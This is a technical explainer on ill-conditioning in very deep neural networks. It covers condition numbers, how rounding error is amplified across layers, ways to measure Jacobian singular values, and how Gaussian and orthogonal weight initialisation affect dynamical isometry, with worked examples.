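# Ill-conditioning in very deep neural networks and their sensitivity to small numerical perturbations

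## Condition numbers, layers and rounding errors

A neural network is a function made by chaining together many simpler functions, called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers, and the next layer takes the result as its input. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the network can perform a task such as recognising handwritten digits or predicting the next word of a text. Large networks commonly have dozens of layers, and researchers have trained some with a thousand or more.

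Each layer of a deep network stretches some changes in its input and shrinks others, and these effects multiply from layer to layer. After enough layers, two inputs that differ only in their last stored digit can produce visibly different outputs. Two quite different inputs can also end up so close together that they round to the same stored numbers. Either effect can make a trained network's outputs inaccurate or stall training.

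In numerical analysis, a condition number measures how sensitive the answer to a problem is to small changes in the data, and a problem is ill-conditioned when that number is large. Nicholas Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, credits the general theory to J. R. Rice, who published it in 1966, and adds that what counts as "large" depends on the problem. For neural networks, it depends mostly on how many digits the computer carries.

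### Layers, Jacobians and singular values

The simplest layer multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W and then applies a fixed function φ, the activation, to each entry of the result, giving φ(Wz). Two common activations are tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Language models take text as input, so they first turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, and sensitivity analyses of these models start from those vectors.

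If the input x of a function f changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by approximately J(x)δ. J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. A network generally has a different Jacobian at every input.

Any matrix turns a sphere of small input changes into an ellipsoid of output changes. The singular values of the matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks along the axes of that ellipsoid, with σmax the largest and σmin the smallest. Their ratio is the matrix condition number:

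κ = σmax / σmin

κ is 1 for an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, and infinite for a singular matrix, which maps at least one direction to zero. Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant leaves κ unchanged, so κ does not measure the overall gain, the factor by which a layer enlarges or shrinks a signal.

The relative condition number at an input answers a more specific question: if x changes by a small percentage, by how large a percentage can f(x) change? For a differentiable function it equals

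cond(f, x) = ‖J(x)‖ ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and ‖J(x)‖ is σmax of the Jacobian. Unlike κ, this number can fall below 1. Higham's example is the logarithm, for which it is 1/|log x|. At x = e¹⁰, about 22,000, taking the logarithm makes relative errors ten times smaller.

For a linear function f(x) = Ax with a square matrix A, the length of Ax lies between σmin‖x‖ and σmax‖x‖, so cond(f, x) lies between 1 and κ. It reaches κ only when x points in the direction that A shrinks most. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, write that for a linear map the condition number at x equals that of the matrix, but this is true only for x in that direction. Strictly, as Higham points out, κ describes the sensitivity of inverting A. Applying A to a particular vector can be far less sensitive.

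### Why layers multiply

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with L layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, each taken at the numbers that actually reach that layer:

J = J_L · J_{L−1} · … · J_1

For a layer φ(Wz), the factor is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activation. Now let all the layers be square. A product AB cannot stretch any vector by more than σmax(A)σmax(B), and it cannot shrink any vector by more than σmin(A)σmin(B) allows. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives κ(AB) ≤ κ(A)κ(B), and repeating the step across the network gives

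κ(J) ≤ κ(J_1) · κ(J_2) · … · κ(J_L)

Baek (2025), in *Chebyshev Moment Regularization (CMR)*, separates the weights from the activations. If all slopes in layer ℓ lie between μ_ℓ and L_ℓ, then κ(J) is at most the product of all the κ(W_ℓ) times the product of all the ratios L_ℓ/μ_ℓ. (The printed statement of the result has the inequality for σmin the wrong way round. The proof has it right.)

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and only about 0.01 at an input of 3, so one saturated unit can contribute a factor of 100 to the bound. ReLU has slope zero for negative inputs, so a single unit with a negative input makes μ_ℓ zero and the bound infinite. A narrow layer can also make the Jacobian singular, even if each step is perfectly conditioned on its own, as when a network maps two numbers to one and then back to two.

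The product of the layers' condition numbers is also only an upper bound on the condition number of the whole network. A layer diag(1.1, 0.9), which multiplies its first input by 1.1 and its second by 0.9, has κ of 1.22. Adding a layer diag(0.9, 1.1) after it multiplies both inputs by 0.99 overall, so the pair has κ of exactly 1, although the bound is 1.49. The condition number grows as fast as the bound only when successive layers stretch the same directions. One way to avoid the problem is to keep all singular values of the Jacobian near 1, a state called dynamical isometry.

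### A hundred layers, worked through

A network of 100 identical layers diag(1.1, 0.9), without activations, multiplies the first component of its input by 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 13,781, and the second by 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 2.66 × 10⁻⁵. The matrix condition number of the whole network is therefore about 5.2 × 10⁸, although each layer's is only about 1.22. This equals the upper bound, the product of the layers' condition numbers, because every layer stretches the same direction and shrinks the same direction.

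For an input along the weak direction, (0, 1), the exact output is (0, 2.66 × 10⁻⁵). A single rounding error in float32, the standard 32-bit number format, has a relative size of at most about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. If the first entry of the input carries an error of that size, the network multiplies it by 13,781 and returns roughly 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ in the first position. This error is about 31 times as large as the correct output, so the result points almost entirely in the wrong direction.

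The same network, with the same κ, is well-conditioned at the input (1, 1). The output is (13,781, 2.66 × 10⁻⁵), and the relative condition number is 13,781 × √2 / 13,781, or about 1.41, so a relative error in the input grows by at most a factor of √2 across all hundred layers.

Badly conditioned inputs are also rare in this network. The relative condition number at an input is roughly one divided by its angle from the weak direction, in radians, unless that angle is tiny. It exceeds 1,000 only for inputs within a thousandth of a radian of the weak axis, which is about one direction in 1,600. This rarity doesn't help if the quantity of interest lies there, but κ alone doesn't measure how often that happens.

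In the example, float32 multiplies 0 by 1.1 and gets exactly 0, so the layers as written would never create the harmful error themselves. It must already be in the input. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes normwise condition numbers, which compare the length of an error with the length of the whole vector, from componentwise ones, which compare each entry's error with that entry. Measured componentwise, the diagonal network has condition number 1. Real layers mix their entries, however, and rounding can then create the harmful error. If the coordinates are rotated by 30 degrees, the weak direction becomes (−0.5, 0.866…), which float32 cannot store exactly. The rounding error now has a part along the strong direction, and the layers amplify that part.

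A large κ can arise without any amplification. A hundred layers diag(1, 0.8) have κ of about 4.9 × 10⁹, nearly ten times more than before, yet no change in the input grows. Instead, the layers lose information. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2) come out as (1, 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰) and (1, 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰), and if a later layer adds the two entries in float32, both sums round to exactly 1 and no later layer can recover the difference. *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space* (Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy, 2018) similarly notes that a single layer's matrix can be ill-conditioned because σmax is high, because σmin is low, or both.

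Their measurements also show that κ tracks robustness only loosely in practice. They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and recorded the largest κ of any layer. It was 17.6 in a network with two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters over the image) and 996 in a network of fully connected layers. They then attacked the convolutional network by shifting every pixel by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that harmed its performance most. It classified only 2.4% of the images correctly. Training on attacked images raised this to 87.3% but also raised the largest κ to 121.8, so κ alone does not rank networks by robustness. A penalty that pushed the weights towards orthogonal matrices then lowered κ to 23.5 and raised accuracy to 97.9%, which suggests that conditioning may well contribute.

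A layer's condition number κ does not depend on its overall gain. Baek started a 15-layer tanh network from orthogonal matrices multiplied by 0.06, and with ordinary training its accuracy on ten digits stayed at about 10%, which is chance. Baek attributes this to ill-conditioning and reports a mean layer κ of about 3,900 for the network without his remedy. But a scaled orthogonal matrix has a κ of 1, so the starting weights were perfectly conditioned. Fifteen factors of 0.06 shrink a signal to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of its size, which seems at least as likely a cause.

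### Floating-point numbers and rounding

Computers store real numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines a floating-point number with precision p as a number of the form M × 2^(e−p+1), where M is a whole number of at most p binary digits and e is an exponent within a fixed range. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore doubles at each power of two. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google introduced for neural networks, the neighbours of 65,536 are 65,280 and 66,048.

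When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the computer rounds it to the nearest one. The largest relative error of one such rounding is the unit roundoff, u = 2^(−p). Most error analysis uses what Boldo and colleagues call the standard model, in which the computed value of a + b, a − b, a × b or a / b equals the exact value times (1 + ε), with |ε| at most u. For the network of diag(1.1, 0.9) layers, the last column below gives the depth at which one rounding error in the strong direction becomes as large as a signal in the weak direction.

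| Format | Precision p | Unit roundoff u | Largest number | Layers until the error matches the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | about 183 |
| float32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 83 |
| float16 | 11 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁴ | about 38 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 28 |

This network loses about 0.29 binary digits of accuracy per layer, so extra precision delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. Bfloat16 performs worst because it sacrifices precision to keep nearly the same range as float32. Its designers chose this tradeoff because Google's experiments suggested that training is more sensitive to range than to precision.

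The standard model fails for results too large to store, and its relative error bound can fail for results very close to zero. Boldo and colleagues also warn that manufacturers often document the arithmetic of machine-learning hardware poorly, which makes it hard to prove anything about a computation on it.

Rounding also makes floating-point addition non-associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). For example, bfloat16 can store only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Every layer of a neural network computes long sums, and a processor that splits a sum differently among its parallel units may get a slightly different answer from the same numbers.

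Rounding can cause larger errors in long sums. Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* sums the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic. In bfloat16 the total stops growing at 5.0625 after 65 terms, because each further term is too small to change it. The same happens in float16 at 7.0859 after 513 terms, and in float32 at 15.404 after 2,097,152 terms.

### From rounding error to wrong answer

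Numerical analysts separate the error of an algorithm from the sensitivity of the problem that it solves. The forward error is the distance between the computed output and the output that exact arithmetic would give. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed output exactly right. In Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) the two are linked by a rule of thumb, with both errors in relative terms:

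forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

James Wilkinson developed this approach in the 1950s and 1960s. It is useful because it separates error due to the algorithm from error due to the problem. A good algorithm keeps the backward error near u, and any further error comes from the problem.

Subtraction is the simplest case. The exact answer to 1.000001 − 1 is 10⁻⁶. The relative condition number of this subtraction is about 2 × 10⁶, so a relative input error of 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ could change the answer by up to 12%. Float32 stores 1.000001 as roughly 1.00000095 and returns 9.54 × 10⁻⁷, which is 4.6% too low. The subtraction is exact, so all of the error comes from storing the input. Cancelling the correct leading digits makes that error large relative to the answer.

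The rule reproduces the earlier result for the hundred-layer network. At (0, 1), a backward error of one unit roundoff, u, gives a relative error of 5.2 × 10⁸ × 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 31. At (1, 1), the same backward error gives a relative error of only 8.4 × 10⁻⁸. The actual error there is somewhat larger because the calculation rounds at every layer. Budzinskiy and colleagues use a standard lemma that bounds the relative error from n successive roundings by nu/(1 − nu). For a hundred multiplications in float32, this bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, small enough to leave five correct digits.

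The rule describes small errors. For a curved function, the error also includes a term that grows with the square of the input error. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that this term vanishes when the function is linear apart from a constant shift, so the calculation for the hundred-layer network is safe, though it may not be for a real network. A network also does not always have a backward error, since there may be no input that yields the computed output exactly. Error analysts can then follow the rounding errors forwards, layer by layer, and bound their accumulated effect.

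### Measuring conditioning

The most complete method is to compute the whole Jacobian and then its singular value decomposition (SVD), which yields every singular value. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the matrix size. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) reports that for Llama-2-70B, a language model with internal vectors of 8,192 numbers, a single matrix of this kind has 67 million entries per layer. The Jacobian of a whole network with respect to a long text is much larger.

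Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the documentation of the linear algebra library LAPACK, states that each singular value computed by an SVD may be off by a modest multiple of the rounding error times σmax. Large singular values are therefore accurate, but small ones may be entirely rounding error. In the rotated version of the hundred-layer network, a float32 SVD can give a σmin that is off by about 8 × 10⁻⁴, when the true value is 2.66 × 10⁻⁵. As a rough guide, float32 cannot establish a κ much above 1/u, or 1.7 × 10⁷. Establishing a larger κ requires float64 for both the Jacobian calculation and the SVD.

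Power iteration avoids building the matrix by using two operations that machine-learning software computes efficiently: the Jacobian-vector product Jv and the vector-Jacobian product Jᵀw, where Jᵀ is the Jacobian with rows and columns exchanged. Starting from a random vector v, the method replaces v by JᵀJv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Over many rounds, v turns towards the most stretched direction and the length of Jv approaches σmax. Each round multiplies the second direction's component, relative to the first, by (σ₂/σ₁)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) used ten rounds in float32 and stopped when the estimate changed by less than one part in a thousand. Of 1,100 estimates, 98.6% met that criterion.

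Power iteration always underestimates σmax when stopped early, since no vector of length 1 can stretch by more than σmax. Its bigger limitation is that it finds only σmax, while κ also depends on σmin. To find σmin, *MIMFlow* (2026) repeatedly solves a system of linear equations with the matrix JᵀJ + αI, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number that keeps the system solvable. This is slower and less reliable. The condition number of JᵀJ is κ², which is 2.7 × 10¹⁷ in the hundred-layer network, beyond what even float64 can handle. A σmin far below √α is also hard to distinguish from the shift α. Many studies therefore report only σmax, which measures amplification but not lost information.

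An option that needs less computation is to multiply J by a few random vectors and average the squared lengths of the products. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) uses this method to estimate the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. The result describes a typical gain and can hide the largest. Suppose a Jacobian has 4,096 singular values, one equal to 100 and the rest 1. The root-mean-square gain is about 1.9, which does not reveal that the Jacobian stretches one direction a hundredfold.

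Finite differences estimate a derivative from the network's outputs alone. One runs the network at x and again at x + εv, where v is a direction of length 1, and divides the change in output by ε. If ε is too large, the function's curvature distorts the estimate, and if ε is too small, rounding errors in the two outputs dominate because dividing by ε inflates them. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, saw rounding errors inflate the estimate in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Along the most stretched direction, the correct answer was σmax, 615.3, but a single finite difference gave more than 900. No true derivative can exceed σmax, so the excess had to come from rounding. When they added tiny random shifts to the inputs and averaged the results, the estimate dropped to about 600 with ten samples and stayed there with a hundred.

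The 900 is more than measurement error, though. Jacobian-vector products estimate the derivative of the ideal function that the network's formulas define, while finite differences test the program that actually runs, including its rounding. The program's behavior determines whether two computers will agree on an answer. Islam and colleagues prefer to report sensitivity in a chosen direction because the worst case is often too pessimistic for networks with thousands of inputs, but the network may be much more sensitive in a direction nobody tested. All of these methods also describe one input at a time, so a network that behaves well on a hundred test inputs can still be ill-conditioned at the next.

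### Three different things that can be ill-conditioned

So far, "ill-conditioned" has referred to the input-output map, with the weights fixed and the Jacobian J(x) describing how the output responds to changes in the input. Deep learning researchers also use the term for two other objects, and results about one object do not automatically apply to another.

The loss is a single number that depends on a network's weights and measures how badly the network performs on its training data. Its second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. When the curvature is much stronger in some directions than in others, the Hessian has a large κ and simple training methods make slow progress. Power iteration also works on the Hessian, where it finds the direction of strongest curvature. *Taming Curvature* (2026) computes the required products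 of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes roughly as much computation as two backward passes through the network. For a model with d weights, a random starting vector has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the direction of strongest curvature. With a billion weights that is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so power iteration can take many rounds.

A training run is also a function, from the starting weights to the finished network. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) divide the change in final performance by the change in the starting weights. This ratio is an absolute condition number, because it does not divide by the size of the weights or of the performance score. It therefore depends on units, and recording accuracy as a percentage instead of a fraction makes it a hundred times larger. It cannot be meaningfully compared directly with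 a κ or with a relative condition number.

The three objects are connected. The gradients used in training pass backwards through the same layer Jacobians, so a badly conditioned input-output map tends to hurt training as well. But one object can be well conditioned while another is badly conditioned, even in a single linear layer y = Wx. Let x have two uncorrelated entries, the second typically a thousand times smaller than the first, and let the correct solution be the identity matrix, so that y = x. At this solution, the input-output map has κ of 1, but the curvature of a squared-error loss has κ of a million, because the curvature for each weight is proportional to the average square of the input it multiplies. The training run is still stable. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill, multiplies any disturbance in the starting weights by factors between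 −1 and 1 as long as the step is small enough to converge, so a changed digit cannot grow. Summers and Dinneen found similar behaviour in linear models trained as classifiers, where training stayed close to the original run throughout after a one-bit change in the starting weights.

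## Plain networks with random weights: Gaussian against orthogonal initialisation

Researchers usually draw a network's initial weights at random. In a plain network, where each layer replaces its input instead of adding a correction to it, the conditioning of the input-output map at the start of training depends heavily on how they draw these weights. From 2013 to about 2021, researchers compared two methods. Gaussian initialisation draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Orthogonal initialisation makes each weight matrix a random orthogonal matrix, for example by drawing a Gaussian matrix and orthogonalising its columns.

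### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Backpropagation computes the derivatives of the loss that gradient descent needs by passing the output error backwards through the transposed layer Jacobians. Transposing a matrix does not change its singular values, so the backward pass stretches and shrinks the error by the same factors as the forward pass does a signal. In his 1991 thesis, Sepp Hochreiter found that in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, the error signal tends to shrink or grow exponentially.

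Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, illustrates this with a network that has one weight per layer. Its output is the product w₁w₂…w_L, the target is 1, and the derivative for any one weight is the error times the product of all the other weights. In a 100-layer network, the product of the other 99 weights is about 6 × 10²⁹ if every weight is 2, and about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ if every weight is 1/2. Programmers can cap an exploding gradient at a fixed size, but a vanished gradient provides almost no signal for training.

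The usual remedy is to choose the weight variance so that a layer preserves the squared length of its input on average. For a linear layer with n inputs, this variance is 1/n. Sun traces the rule to early work by Yann LeCun and colleagues. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio later proposed 2/(n_in + n_out), a compromise between the forward and backward directions. Kaiming He and colleagues used 2/n for ReLU layers because ReLU removes half of the signal.

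These rules control the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) uses χ for the mean for one layer, which equals n times the variance of the weights times the average squared slope of the activation. Over L layers the mean becomes χ^L. With 200 layers, a χ of 1.1 gives 1.9 × 10⁸ and a χ of 0.9 gives 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The mean neither grows nor shrinks with depth only when χ = 1, which is known as the edge of chaos.

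But this average, like the root-mean-square gain, can hide a wide spread. In a product of Gaussian matrices, the average can stay at 1 while κ grows without limit.

### Two-by-two Gaussian layers

The smallest interesting case is a network without activations whose layers are 2-by-2 matrices of independent standard normal numbers. The distribution of such a matrix G is unchanged by rotation, so its gain has the same distribution along every fixed direction, which is that of the length of a standard normal vector in the plane. The logarithm of that length has mean ½(ln 2 − γ), about 0.058, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

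G also multiplies areas by |det G|, the base of a parallelogram times its height. The base is the random length just described. The height is the absolute value of a single standard normal number, and its logarithm averages −½(ln 2 + γ), about −0.635. So after L layers σmax is typically around e^(0.058L), and the area factor, σmax times σmin, is around e^((0.058 − 0.635)L). That leaves e^(−0.635L) for σmin, and the ratio is

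κ ≈ e^((0.058 + 0.635)L) = e^(L ln 2) = 2^L

The two growth rates are the Lyapunov exponents of the product. Forrester (2012), in *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices*, quotes a formula by Newman for d-by-d matrices of standard normal numbers:

μ_i = ½(ln 2 + Ψ((d − i + 1)/2)), for i = 1, …, d

where Ψ is the digamma function. For d = 2 the formula needs Ψ(1) = −γ and Ψ(1/2) = −γ − 2 ln 2, and it returns the same two exponents, 0.058 and −0.635.

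Each layer therefore loses one binary digit of precision on average, compared with 0.29 for the diag(1.1, 0.9) layers. κ reaches 1/u after about 8 layers in bfloat16, 24 in float32 and 53 in float64. Individual networks vary widely around this trend, with a standard deviation of about 1.28√L in ln κ. At 100 layers, 2^L is 1.3 × 10³⁰, and about two thirds of random networks have a κ within a factor of 370,000 of that.

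Rescaling the weights does not change κ. Dividing every entry by √2 brings the mean squared singular value to 1, but it lowers both exponents by 0.347. Even σmax then shrinks by about 25% per layer and is typically around 3 × 10⁻¹³ after 100 layers. The average squared gain over all random draws is still exactly 1, because very rare networks with enormous gains offset the small gains of the rest.

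Wider layers make κ worse. By Newman's formula, the κ of a product of 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrices eventually grows about 60-fold per layer.

### Very wide Gaussian layers

In a wide network, κ depends on the most shrunken of a thousand or more directions, and losing that one direction may do no harm. Pennington and colleagues therefore studied the whole distribution of squared singular values, using free probability, a theory of large random matrices whose directions are unrelated to one another.

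The largest squared singular value of a wide Gaussian linear network follows from a short calculation. For a number λ above every squared singular value, let M be the average of s²/(λ − s²) over all the singular values s. For L Gaussian layers with a mean squared gain of 1, free probability gives

λ = (1 + M)^(L+1) / M

As λ comes down from infinity towards the largest squared singular value, M rises from zero. The formula allows this only until λ reaches its minimum, so that minimum is the largest squared singular value. Setting the derivative of ln λ to zero gives (L + 1)/(1 + M) = 1/M, so M = 1/L, and therefore

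σmax² = (L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L ≈ eL

This agrees with the result in Pennington and colleagues, who obtain it from an explicit formula for the density of the singular values. For one layer it gives 4, which matches the known σmax of 2 for a large square Gaussian matrix. For 100 layers it gives 273, so σmax is about 16.5. (The paper sometimes describes σmax itself as growing linearly with depth. By its own formula the square does, and σmax grows like √L.)

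A maximum gain of 16.5 after 100 layers is mild, and the damage comes from the small singular values. The squared singular values have a mean of 1 but a variance of L, which is possible only if most of them are close to zero. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) had already shown this numerically in products of 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrices. A random vector keeps its length on average, but almost all of that length ends up in a few directions. The same happens to errors as they propagate backwards, so the early layers receive almost no information about most kinds of mistake.

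### Why the order of the limits matters

With the mean squared gain fixed at 1, a typical network of width 2 shrinks every signal exponentially with depth, while a network of infinite width preserves the length of a typical signal at any fixed depth. Hanin and Nica (2018) explain this difference in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*. For L Gaussian linear layers of width n, the squared gain along a fixed direction is a product of L independent random factors. Each factor is the average of n squared standard normal numbers, so it has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/n).

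If the width goes to infinity first, every factor becomes 1 and the logarithm of the gain is zero at any depth. If the width stays fixed while the depth grows, each factor keeps fluctuating. The average logarithm of a fluctuating quantity with mean 1 is negative, here about −1/n, so the total drifts towards minus infinity. (The paper prints this limit as plus infinity, which appears to be a sign error.)

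When depth and width grow in proportion, the logarithm of the squared gain approaches a normal distribution with mean −β/2 and variance β. For Gaussian weights and L layers of equal width n, β is 2L/n in a linear network and 5L/n in a ReLU network, so the distribution depends on the ratio of depth to width. For a 100-layer ReLU network with 1,000 units per layer, β is 0.5 and the median squared gain is 0.78. With 100 units per layer, β is 5 and the median is 0.08. Only about 13% of these narrower networks have a squared gain above 1, although the mean over all of them is 1.

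These figures are approximate because the theorem's error bound is loose at such widths, but the approximation seems to work well. Even at width 2, where the theorem gives no useful guarantee, the approximate drift is −0.5 per linear layer, compared with an exact value of −0.577.

### Orthogonal weights in linear networks

A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so a linear network with orthogonal weights has perfect dynamical isometry at any depth or width. Saxe and colleagues, who introduced the term, defined it slightly more loosely, as having as many singular values as possible close to some common constant.

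They tested its effect on training with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each depth, they tried twenty learning rates (the size of each training step) and kept the one that trained fastest. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed training error grew with depth for independent random weights on the Glorot and Bengio scale, but not for orthogonal weights.

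Their theory explains why the number of steps can stay finite. Suppose the layers are aligned, so that a signal entering along one direction stays separate from all the others, and each layer multiplies it by the same factor a. The network's gain in that direction is u = a^L, and training has to move u to some target s. In a very deep network, gradient descent changes u at a rate proportional to

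L u² (s − u)

The factor L would make deeper networks learn faster, but the loss also curves more steeply with depth, so the largest safe learning rate falls as 1/L and cancels the speedup. The remaining factor, u², makes progress very slow while u is small, and the extra delay due to depth is proportional to the initial value of 1/u. Orthogonal weights start every direction at a gain of 1, whereas Gaussian weights start most directions near zero, which fits the slow training that Saxe and colleagues observed.

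*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020) later proved that training converges faster from orthogonal weights than from Gaussian ones. According to Huang, Du and Xu's summary of the result in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization* (2020), efficient training from Gaussian weights needs a width proportional to the depth, while the width needed with orthogonal weights does not depend on depth.

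The results so far are for linear networks, which are useless in practice because 100 linear layers can compute only what a single matrix can. Saxe and colleagues also computed singular values for 100-layer tanh networks with orthogonal weights. With a weight gain of 1, a substantial share of the singular values stayed in a moderate range. With a gain below 1 they became extremely small, and with a gain above 1 they spread out.

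### Tanh and ReLU

With activations, orthogonal weights take care of only the W in each layer's Jacobian DW. The singular values stay together only if nearly all the slopes in D are also equal. Pennington and colleagues worked this out for ReLU and for hard tanh, a simplified tanh that has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 outside. In both cases the answer depends on p, the fraction of units with slope 1. At χ = 1, the variance of the squared singular values is

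- L/p with Gaussian weights
- L(1 − p)/p with orthogonal weights

Since p cannot exceed 1, the Gaussian variance is always at least L, so it grows with depth whatever the scale. Bringing p close to 1 makes the orthogonal variance small, but this is impossible with ReLU, because its inputs are negative half the time whatever their size, which fixes p at 1/2. Each ReLU layer removes half the directions and has to stretch the rest to compensate, and the next layer removes a different half.

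Hard tanh is different because smaller inputs saturate fewer units. Pennington and colleagues suggest keeping a fraction p ≈ 1 − 1/L of the units in the linear range, which is 99.5% for 200 layers. This requires the inputs to the activation to have a variance of about 0.13. The table applies their formulas to very wide networks of 200 layers, all with a mean squared singular value of 1.

| Activation | Gaussian weights: variance of σ² | Gaussian weights: largest σ² | Orthogonal weights: variance of σ² | Orthogonal weights: largest σ² |
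|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 200 | 545 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU | 400 | 1,087 | 200 | 542 |
| Hard tanh, p = 0.995 | 201 | 548 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

The singular values of an orthogonal ReLU network are thus spread about as widely as those of a Gaussian linear one. Even the best entry for hard tanh has an infinite κ, because 0.5% of the units in each layer saturate and have slope zero. Dynamical isometry therefore describes only the bulk of the singular values here. Ordinary tanh behaves similarly, but its slopes are never exactly zero.

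The theory assumes infinite width, so Pennington and colleagues tested it on networks with 200 layers of 400 units. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and averaged the results over 30 random starts. They compared three settings, all with χ = 1: tanh in its nearly linear range, tanh with larger weights, and ReLU. Orthogonal weights clearly beat Gaussian ones only in the nearly linear setting, as the theory predicts. With orthogonal weights, the nearly linear networks also learned orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The ranking was the same under four optimisers, and in the nearly linear setting the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of optimiser.

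For orthogonal tanh networks, the number of training steps needed to reach about 25% accuracy grew only as √L. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on this task, so the step count measures early progress.

### The 10,000-layer convolutional network

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, and it was not obvious how to make those orthogonal. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) gave two ways to do this and used one to train a plain tanh network with 10,000 layers.

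Each convolutional layer in the network computes a new pixel from a 3-by-3 patch of old ones, and each pixel is a list of 128 numbers, called channels. The first construction spreads random weights evenly over the nine positions of the patch, and the layer preserves the length of its input exactly. The second, Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, puts a random 128-by-128 orthogonal matrix at the centre of the patch and zeros in the other eight positions. Each Delta-Orthogonal layer therefore starts by applying one rotation to every pixel, without mixing neighbouring pixels. The network learns to mix them during training.

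Both constructions produce well-conditioned layers, but the resulting networks did not generalise equally well. With evenly spread weights, networks on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy, except the deepest (8,192 layers), which the researchers stopped training early. Accuracy on new images fell as depth increased, to about 70% at 2,048 layers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this fall to repeated averaging over neighbouring pixels. In their theory, only spatially uniform patterns survive this averaging at great depth. A network can therefore generalise poorly even when its Jacobian has good singular values.

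With Delta-Orthogonal weights, networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers all trained in about the same number of passes through the data. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. It used neither residual connections nor normalisation layers, the two standard remedies for ill-conditioning.

To isolate the effect of orthogonality, Xiao and colleagues also trained a 4,000-layer network on MNIST from Gaussian and orthogonal initial weights with the same variance. The orthogonal network exceeded 60% test accuracy after one pass through the data and reached 95% after about seven. The Gaussian network was still below 60% after about sixty passes.

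The depth-to-width ratio may be one reason for the large gap. For a Gaussian linear network with 10,000 layers of width 128, the formula from Hanin and Nica gives a median squared gain of about 10⁻³⁴, even with the average fixed at 1. At 4,000 layers, the median is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Orthogonal matrices cause no such decline at any width. These figures are only rough guides, since the real networks were convolutional and used tanh.

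### Isometry during training and final accuracy

Orthogonal initialisation makes the weight matrices orthogonal only at the start of training. Ordinary gradient descent does not keep them orthogonal, and neither do optimisers that orthogonalise each weight update. Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values of their tanh networks during training and found that isometry lasted for some time and then decayed.

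The networks that started closest to perfect isometry keep the inputs to each tanh so small that the tanh is almost exactly linear. Networks with a small but clearly nonzero input variance preserved isometry better later in training, learned fastest and had the best test accuracy.

Murray, Abrol and Tanner (2021), in *Activation Function Design for Deep Networks*, also object to pushing the inputs of tanh towards zero. The usual method, shrinking the variance of the biases (constants that each layer adds before the activation), typically makes the signal fade with depth. They propose instead an activation that is exactly linear over a wide interval around zero and bounded outside it. In their analysis, the spread of the singular values depends on the ratio of the bias variance to the squared width of that interval, so widening the interval has the same effect on the spread as shrinking the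 bias variance. In their experiments, widening it improved training time and accuracy.

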